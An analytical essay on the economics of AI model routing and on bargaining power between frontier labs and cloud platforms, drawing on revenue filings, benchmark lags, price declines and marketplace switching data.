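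Routing some requests to a cheaper model can save a lot of money. In a hypothetical case where the frontier model costs $1 per request, 100 requests cost $100. If a router sends 80 of them to a model at a tenth of the price, those cost $8 and the other 20 cost $20, so the bill falls to $28.

The lab's income from this customer falls by 80%, from 100 to 20, but the lab still collects about 71% of the remaining bill of 28. Halving the small model's price again would save the customer only 4, while halving the frontier price would save 10. A company that routes well therefore depends on the lab for fewer requests, but the lab's price still matters a lot to it.

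Hard requests also tend to be longer. If each of the 20 hard requests uses four times as much computing as an easy one, the original bill is 160, and routing cuts it to 88, or 55% of the original. For long-running agents, the gap between easy and hard work could be much wider.

The router's mistakes also cost money. Suppose that 4 of the 80 requests sent to the small model were hard ones that it got wrong. Routing saved the cost of 72 frontier requests, so it still pays off if each error costs the business less than 18 frontier requests. At 5 cents a request, that is 90 cents, or less than a minute and a half of work by an employee who costs $40 an hour. Because model calls are cheap compared with labor, a router that is right 95% of the time can easily lose money on work where somebody has to repair the errors.

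*RouteLLM* (Ong et al., 2024) tested routers that sent each question to either GPT-4 or Mixtral, a much cheaper open-weight model. The routers were trained mostly on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. While keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance, they cut costs by over 85% on a set of open-ended chat questions, 45% on a multiple-choice knowledge test and 35% on school maths problems. Both models are old now, but routing probably still saves most where answers are hard to mark wrong.

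A system can also use several models on the same job. GitHub Copilot Fusion, a coding product, does this, and Nadella writes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put it at the top of its coding agent index in late November 2026. He credits the system as a whole and doesn't name the models inside it, so the ranking is good evidence that a harness adds value but weaker evidence that Microsoft could drop any particular lab.

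### How many customers use several models

In July Microsoft said its catalogue had over 11,000 models, including the latest from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as well as its own. That count can't measure whether one model could replace another. It counts a model that nobody runs the same as one that handles half the traffic, and it would rise if developers uploaded a thousand variants of one open-weight model. A company would have more bargaining power with three models that could each do the whole job than with 11,000 that could not.

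Nadella also said in July that the number of customers building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Microsoft didn't publish the starting number. Its developer platform, Foundry, had 100,000 customers, so if the figure refers to them, the increase could have been from 200 to 1,000 or from 20,000 to all 100,000. The figure also counts customers, not requests, so a company that tried Claude once could count the same as one that splits its work evenly among providers.

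A company that uses two model providers may still need both. Levi Strauss, Nadella's example, uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic as it brings more than 1,000 agents into one platform. If it picks whichever lab is better for each agent, the models are complements, and losing either lab would leave some agents with a worse model.

The evidence from Copilot is more useful because Microsoft chooses the models there. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that 90% of Copilot queries in the September quarter used a new automatic mode that picks a model for each task. Nadella said this makes models compete for every prompt. That share may reflect a default setting as much as users' preferences, but this hardly affects Microsoft's bargaining position, because it can now move a large volume of work from one lab to another without asking users. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how the work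 is divided, so OpenAI may still handle most of it.

Microsoft moved to this system at least as much for quality as for cost. In 2025 Copilot's Office features relied on OpenAI alone, and customers complained that the assistant was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays The Information's account that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed to Nadella that summer that the company pay Anthropic for its models, an idea Lamanna says was "heresy" at the time. The episode shows that Microsoft could bring in a second lab. It also suggests that the two labs' models were not interchangeable, since Microsoft would have had little reason to pay for Anthropic's if OpenAI's had worked as well.

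### What it costs to swap a model

The main objection to Nadella's view comes from the people who build these systems. They adjust prompts by trial and error until a given model works as intended, then design tools around its usual behavior and tests around its typical mistakes. An equally capable new model may still fail because the prompts, tools and tests were made for the old one.

Few public measurements of the cost of switching models exist, and most cover only prompts. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) kept the content of prompts the same and changed only formatting, such as spacing and separators. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model, accuracy on a task could differ by up to 76 percentage points between formats. How well a format worked with one model only weakly predicted how well it worked with another. Today's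 frontier models are probably much less fragile, but a team that has spent months refining prompts for one model still shouldn't assume they will work as well with another.

Switching models in the middle of a job also takes extra computation. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. A model from another family can't use that cache, so it has to process the conversation from the start. InternetUA's *Сатья Наделла про майбутнє AI та нову еру Microsoft* (2026) lists a way to reuse the cache across families among the standards the industry needs to make models interchangeable.

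Suppose an agent has accumulated 100,000 tokens of history, and reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. The frontier model can reread its cached history for the price of 10,000 uncached tokens. Reading that history with a model a tenth as expensive costs the same, because that model has no cache yet and must read all 100,000 tokens at its full price. On that step, the switch saves money only on the new text the model writes. Routing therefore works best between separate requests, and less well inside the long agent sessions that are becoming a larger part of the business.

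A company can reduce these costs by preparing for them, as Nadella in effect advises, but preparation takes skilled people. In July Microsoft launched a division, Microsoft Frontier Co., that will place 6,000 industry and engineering experts inside customers' businesses to build and improve AI systems. In a trial over the previous year, Microsoft completed more than 330 projects with 164 customers. These engineers do much more than make models replaceable, but Unilever also had Microsoft's help with its move. A smaller firm may find it cheaper to stay with one lab.

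Microsoft has not always kept its own products separate from particular models. Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out multi-step office tasks, went on general sale in June 2026. That month Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* noted that there appeared to be no documentation for using Cowork with any models except Anthropic's, and that Microsoft's own documentation was consistent with this. A few weeks later Nadella told investors that every model was substitutable. Microsoft may have added other models since, but its new flagship agent seems to have started out tied to one lab.

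In a November interview on the Pragmatic Engineer podcast, Nadella repeated that a company which ties its business logic, memory and context to one closed model gives up control of its own technology, according to 虎嗅网's *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese transcript. He also conceded that when models make a big leap, developers have to tear down the product built on top and start again, as AI coding tools did in moving from GitHub Copilot to Cursor to Claude Code. If that is right, a company can swap one model for another of the same generation fairly easily, but a new generation can make the harness obsolete. Claude Code, the most recent of his three examples, came from Anthropic, which also trains the models inside it.

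## The case that leading labs keep the upper hand

If a leap in model quality can make a harness obsolete, as Nadella concedes, the lab that makes the leap has power over everyone who built a harness. People who expect the leading labs to keep the upper hand argue that difficult tasks require the best available model, so a platform needs the lab that makes it. They add that the lab can sell directly to customers, leaving the cloud company to supply the machines.

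Some investors think the leading labs will keep the upper hand. In June PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, gave Anthropic 9.0 out of 10 for "moat durability". It cited SWE-bench Pro, a test of whether models can solve real software problems, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. But Anthropic doesn't seem to think that its present lead would protect it for long. It filed to list its shares in October, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

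### How small errors add up

An agent does a job in steps, such as opening a file, running a search, changing a line of code and reading the result. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake spoils the job. The agent then finishes an *n*-step job with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that is 99% reliable per step finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that is 99.9% reliable per step finishes it about 90% of the time.

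A model that scores 99 percent on a test of single steps makes ten times as many mistakes as one that scores 99.9 percent, even though most buyers would call those scores a tie. The difference in mistakes grows with the length of the job.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

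A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step job, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance on a 693-step job. If a failed 100-step job costs $200 to fix, failures cost the customer an average of $127 per job with the weaker model and $19 with the better one. The customer should be willing to pay up to $108 more per job for the better model, which is probably far more than the difference in computing cost.

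The gap PitchBook cited would grow in the same way. If a project required completing five SWE-bench Pro tasks, Opus 4.8 would succeed about 16% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 7%.

The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions favour the labs. Real agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes. More importantly for Microsoft, the harness can catch errors too. Suppose it checks the 99% model's work after every ten steps and repeats any block that fails. Each block succeeds about 90% of the time, so with perfect checks the job always finishes correctly and takes about 111 steps on average instead of 100. If the checks miss one bad block in ten, the job still succeeds about 90% of the time, as often as the 99.9% model does without checks.

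The checks also raise the better model's success rate, to about 99%, so a customer who can't tolerate failure would still want it. But many customers would accept 90% at a much lower price, particularly if someone reviews the work anyway.

How well this works depends on whether the work is easy to check. Tests can show whether a program works, but a mistake in a legal opinion may come to light only years later, in court. The reliability argument is therefore strongest for long jobs that are hard to check, and weak for the invoices and trade claims that Nadella often cites. Even for the hard jobs, it shows only that a platform needs a leading model. It gives Microsoft no reason to prefer OpenAI's unless OpenAI stays ahead.

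### Whether AI research will widen the lead

So far no lab has stayed ahead for long, and the model behind PitchBook's high score is a good example. Mowshowitz writes that by the third quarter Anthropic was going through a rough patch in the practical quality of its models relative to rivals'. People disliked Opus 4.8 and the versions before and after it, while OpenAI's Astra model impressed them. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% that quarter, after growing 144% in the one before. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about data retention and a possible summer lull, so model quality may not explain all of the slowdown. A few months earlier, in April, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

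These reversals suggest that customers care about quality and that a lead can disappear within months. A platform that sells both labs' models can sell more of whichever is ahead. The labs could gain a lasting advantage only if these reversals stopped, and the best evidence that they might comes from a study of Anthropic.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models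 About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on this measure (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

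Faster research can widen the gap in ability between the leading lab and a follower without lengthening the leader's lead in time. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and each lab's own models speed up its research. The follower speeds up six months after the leader, so it stays six months behind. But at double speed, six months contain a year of progress at the old rate, so the follower's model is about twice as far behind in ability as before. That would hurt a platform that relies on the second-best lab.

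The delay itself would grow only if the leader had some further advantage, such as more computing power. It could shrink, because the follower's researchers can use the leader's models in their own work as long as the leader sells access to them.

METR's evidence isn't enough to tell which of these is happening, because it covers only one lab. If OpenAI and Google have sped up as much as Anthropic, the order of the labs may not change. The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent doubling is measurement error. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

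The public can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its competitors would move faster if they had this information. That supports the idea that the lab has an advantage worth protecting, but it also means that part of the advantage consists of secrets, which Luke Sernau warned his Google colleagues in 2023 that departing employees take with them.

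### The models that labs keep for themselves

A follower can't use the leader's best model if the leader doesn't sell it. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2 in a risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to the company's Mythos model. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company said it was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them.

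OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model that month for a different reason. It could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, meaning that the model might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety work. On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers therefore waited a few weeks for most of the model and longer for those cyber abilities.

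The November reports were more serious. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees no longer believe the strongest of these can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house. Insiders disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

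Accounts from anonymous employees are good evidence of what people inside the labs believe, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is. METR's data give some independent support. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that internal models show progress has sped up beyond a single jump at Mythos, which someone looking only at public models could still dispute. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) If he is right, the models a platform can resell have been improving more slowly than those the labs keep.

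The cloud companies probably couldn't force Anthropic to sell a model it wanted to keep. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. After the share offering, a company formed by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Amazon is expected to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026), but their shares generally carry no votes.

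If labs withheld models, they would limit how good the products of a platform like Microsoft could be, because the harness that Nadella describes can switch only among models that somebody offers. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 and may give it, unlike other resellers, a claim to unreleased ones. Even if it obtained such a model, Microsoft would have to decide whether to put something its makers considered too dangerous to sell into Word and Excel.

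The clearest way for a lab to cut a platform out entirely would be to have a withheld model write software or design a chip, then sell the result instead of access to the model. Cloud companies earn money on model access by billing for each request, and there would be no customer requests to bill. This is still hypothetical, since Anthropic has described only internal uses of Model 2.

If leading labs withhold their best models, however, the models on the market would become more interchangeable. If the leader's public model stays the same for a year, a lab that is a year behind will sell an equally good one by the end of it. Microsoft could then bargain harder over the models it can buy, and Amazon would have access to no better models than Microsoft. Google, which has its own lab, could still use its own unreleased models.

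The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing than ordinary users do. He argues that a lab would therefore have an advantage even if everyone had the same model. This matters less for Microsoft than for most of its customers, because Microsoft has the data centres to run models on that scale.

### Selling past the platform

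A lab that makes a model can also sell products built on it. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and Anthropic sells Claude and Claude Code. When a customer signs up with the lab, the lab gets the billing relationship and learns how the customer uses AI, while the cloud company gets an order for computing.

OpenAI's consumer business is far larger than Anthropic's. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Google's Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic's customers are mostly businesses, which are also Microsoft's main market.

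Anthropic's IPO filing shows how much a leading lab sells directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Figures for earlier years come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article based on a draft of the filing that Reuters obtained. The totals come from Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these numbers.

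| Period | Total revenue | Share through clouds | Through clouds | Other sales, mostly direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $8.5 billion |

Both sides can cite this table. Anthropic sold about three and a half times as much outside the clouds in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so it can clearly win customers without a platform's help. But the clouds' share of its sales rose from a ninth to almost half while Anthropic was becoming a leader. If a better model let a lab do without the platforms, that share should have fallen.

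OpenAI hasn't published a comparable split, but leaked figures allow a rough estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic count cloud sales differently. Anthropic books the full price the customer pays and treats the cloud provider's cut as a marketing cost, arguing that Anthropic sets the price and is responsible for the service. OpenAI told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to Reuters' reporting in 龙's article. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) identifies this accounting difference as the biggest one between the two companies' headline numbers.

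In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion. The earlier figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, so the $20 billion difference is money that customers paid to partners and that OpenAI doesn't count. At most 71% of spending on OpenAI's products therefore goes to OpenAI directly. This estimate is loose because the figures are leaked and annualized, but OpenAI does seem to sell more of its output directly than Anthropic does, as ChatGPT's size would suggest.

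### What the clouds still take

Large companies often find it easier to buy a model from their cloud provider than from a lab. They have already agreed security and payment terms with the provider, and many have committed to spending a certain amount with it, which can include marketplace purchases. A manager who wants Claude can add it to the existing contract instead of getting legal approval for a new supplier. Anthropic told investors that it can reach customers through Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a scale that would be hard for any one organisation to copy.

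Anthropic pays less for that reach than one might expect. By Reuters' calculation, which 龙 reproduces, it paid Amazon and Google about $351 million for distribution in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales through their clouds, leaving it about 84 cents before its other costs. Microsoft, by contrast, now keeps all the revenue when it sells one of OpenAI's GPT models on Azure, though it also pays for the computing, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, a lab that several clouds are competing to carry seems to get better terms than one that signed an exclusive deal early on.

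The distribution fee is only part of what the cloud companies earn. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, both for training and for answering customers. Amazon and Google are its two largest computing suppliers. At that rate, a $100 sale through a marketplace brings the cloud companies and other suppliers about $64, made up of a $16 fee and $48 for computing and infrastructure. If every marketplace customer bought directly instead, Anthropic would save the fee but still owe the $48. Even if the cloud companies only supplied computing capacity, they would have a fairly good business while demand holds up.

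Cloud providers also have some power over the labs that sell through them. They can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warns that this could affect how they allocate computing and how hard they promote its models. And they collect much of what its customers pay. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of which was to come through Amazon and Google.

Large platforms have also invested in the labs. Amazon alone had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes, and it profits when the lab does well. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter. Anthropic is no longer short of money, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it has agreed to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google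 and Microsoft, by Rijo's count, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's compute commitments could put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slows. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter, so an 8.4% fall in revenue would have eliminated the profit if costs had stayed the same.

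Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the June quarter, although some buyers are already looking for cheaper models. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios in June that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating", but that is one executive's view.

A lab with large fixed bills and customers who can leave is not in a strong position to refuse help from a cloud provider's sales force. But the provider is also at risk. Anthropic has promised Amazon that it will spend at least $110 billion by April 2036, and if Anthropic's customers left, Amazon could collect only what Anthropic could still pay.

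## How much model quality has converged, and whether buyers care

Customers who can leave a lab at any time will do so only if another model does their work as well, or if they can't tell the difference. Convergence may mean that the top labs have caught up with one another, or that open-weight models have caught up with closed ones. There is also a gap between the models labs sell and those they keep to themselves. Each gap matters to Microsoft for a different reason. To replace GPT in difficult work, it would probably need another top lab's model, while open-weight models matter more for cutting the cost of routine work.

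### The top labs are a few months apart

METR's study of Anthropic used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch's original index. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A gap in points can therefore be roughly converted into months, as the table does for some leading models that Epoch had scored by late May 2026.

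| Model | Developer | Released | ECI score | Months behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 159.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2026 | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within three months of one another. Gemini's gap is about as large as expected, since it came out two months before GPT-5.5 Pro. Differences this small are also hard to tell from noise. Epoch's uncertainty range is 155 to 166 for the standard GPT-5.5 and 153 to 164 for Opus 4.7.

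The lead also changes quickly. Google took it on 31 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI retook it 16 days later with o3. By November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top.

An average over many benchmarks can hide differences on particular kinds of work. Opus 4.8, a slightly later Claude model, beat GPT-5.5 by more than ten points on SWE-bench Pro, the coding test that PitchBook cited, although GPT-5.5 had led Opus 4.8's predecessor on the overall index. A platform that needs only a good general model could probably switch from one top lab to another and lose about three months of progress. A company selling a coding tool might notice a much bigger change in quality, for better or worse.

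### Open-weight models are roughly half a year behind

In his 2023 memo, Luke Sernau wrote that the best open models were largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT. Both open and closed models have improved greatly since then. Epoch estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the closed frontier.

That figure depends on a generous test. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

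Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when the Chinese company Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5, so by the stricter test Kimi was at least five months behind on its first day. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared. The average gap in the index is 8 points, which the frontier takes about seven months to gain at its usual pace. This also suggests that four months is a low estimate.

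Measuring the lag on release day makes open models look closer to closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis's index. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, may offer the most useful comparison for a business. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Epoch's researchers also note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. A company's own work is in effect a private test, so the longer lag is probably closer to what it would experience. The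 post has only about 110 data points, though, and deciding which models to count required judgment.

Open-weight models' lags on specialised skills are also mostly longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

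It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. Epoch's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. According to the LessWrong post, the gap was narrowest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

Open models can become more useful to buyers even if their lag stays constant, because a model six months behind today's frontier can do much more than one six months behind the frontier of 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for SemiAnalysis, which also published Sernau's memo. It says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely an exaggeration, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. If this is right, open models are now good enough for a large market even though they still trail the frontier.

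These lags are measured against released models, and Epoch notes that the leading labs don't always release their best. How much unreleased models add to the gap can't be calculated from public benchmarks. Epoch's table, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. At the index's pace of 14 points a year, a lab that held a model back for three months would have a hidden lead of 3.5 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

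### How an easy test makes models look equal

Benchmark scores bunch together as models approach 100%, so a test can show two models as nearly tied when one is much better. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, puts scores from 64 benchmarks on a common scale with a formula from educational testing:

logit(*s*) = *a*(*θ* − *d*)

Here *s* is the fraction of available marks a model earns, *θ* is its capability and *d* is the difficulty of the test. The number *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The logit of *s* is the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*), the ratio of marks earned to marks lost.

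Suppose *a* is 1 and two models have capabilities of 4 and 5. On an easy test with difficulty 0, they score 98.2% and 99.3%. On a hard test with difficulty 4.5, they score 38% and 62%. If the easy test has 200 questions, the difference is about two questions, which could easily be luck. Yet the weaker model makes 2.7 times as many mistakes on the easy test.

Foà, Premoli and Bertolotti examined the results of 209 models released between 2023 and April 2026 on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They found that the best models were approaching saturation, although many others still did much worse. Two labs' models that both score near the top of GPQA may still differ in how well they do a job lasting several hours.

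Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, which inflates the scores of newer models. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that tie his scale together and found a pattern consistent with leakage in six. Removing those six hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but under two of his three methods it greatly changed the estimated gaps between them. Benchmarks seem much better at ranking models than at measuring these gaps, and claims that models have converged depend on the gaps.

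Models still have plenty of room to improve on harder, more realistic work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November, Epoch's staff gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from their own jobs. None of the six met the standard the staff set for an employee. The test covered one organisation's work, but it suggests that a buyer with demanding tasks would notice a better model.

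### The price of a fixed level of quality

Quality that was at the frontier a year or two ago is now extremely cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Epoch tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on the hardest part of GPQA for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

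Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter at the start and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a lab can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology remove it. If an open-weight model takes four to seven months to catch up, the cheapest price for that quality has already dropped by roughly 76% to 92% at the initial rate, so the lab has only a few months to charge a high price.

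Other estimates of the decline are much slower, largely because they measure different things. Epoch tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu uses posted prices for all models on sale to estimate the price per token at constant capability. He finds that it fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, and did not fall in the last six months. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate a fall of 71% a year. They weight prices by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every lab.

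A customer is buying finished work, and a newer model may use more tokens to do it. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. That doesn't contradict Epoch's study, because Zhu's task data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in it. It does mean that a company shouldn't expect its bill for a given job to fall 13-fold in a year unless it keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model.

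The price of a given level of quality falls almost entirely because labs release new models rather than cut the prices of existing ones. On OpenRouter, list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks that Zhang and colleagues observed, and when the price of a popular model changed, it was as likely to rise as to fall.

Many of those new models come from the leading labs. In the GPQA example, OpenAI undercut its own model. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models are less of a threat than they appear, since the frontier labs' models keep getting both better and cheaper. This is a fair point, though the labs might cut prices more slowly without competitors close behind. Microsoft therefore doesn't have to look outside the partnership for cheap, adequate models, and OpenAI's small models may be the easiest replacement for its large ones.

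*The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper from MIT, found that the price of a given benchmark level falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold. If a company that spends $100 a month on AI needs only the same quality next year, a 5-fold fall would reduce its bill to $20. If it always runs the best model for the same amount of work, its bill would rise to at least $300. The lab's prospects depend on how many of its customers always want the best model.

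### What developers do when they can switch easily

OpenRouter is a good place to test whether buyers care about model quality, because a developer can change models there by editing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed 138 weeks of its data, from February 2024 to October 2026, covering 358 model versions from 41 developers. They recorded each version's token volume, price and capability, and tracked its share of the marketplace's revenue as it aged.

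The median frontier model lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4% of that share after a year. GPT-4o rose to 18% of paid revenue but had fallen below 1% a year after launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% in early 2025 and, with no change in its price, lost three quarters of that within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor.

Newer models from rival labs took about four fifths of the lost share. The lab's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely the researchers assumed a lab's models substitute for one another. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

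The rivals' share of the decline is less certain than the decline itself. Comparable rival models come out more than once every two weeks over the life of a leading model, so the researchers could hardly find a month without a release to use as a baseline. They instead assumed that the appeal of older models with unchanged prices stayed constant, and measured everything else against those models. Under most reasonable versions of that assumption, rivals account for 76% to 90% of the decline, but under one of the stricter versions they account for 53%.

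Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much capability and price affect these buyers' choices. Other things being equal, a model one standard deviation more capable than another had about 15 times its share, while halving a model's price multiplied its share by only about 1.6. On those estimates, a weaker model would need to be about 50 times cheaper to make up for one standard deviation of capability. The researchers warn that they probably underestimate the effect of price, since expensive models may have advantages that their data don't capture. But even if buyers cared twice as much about price, the weaker model would have to be about seven times cheaper.

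This is strong evidence that these buyers don't treat models as equal, and also evidence that they aren't loyal to any one lab. Developers moved within months to whichever model was better, usually one from a different lab.

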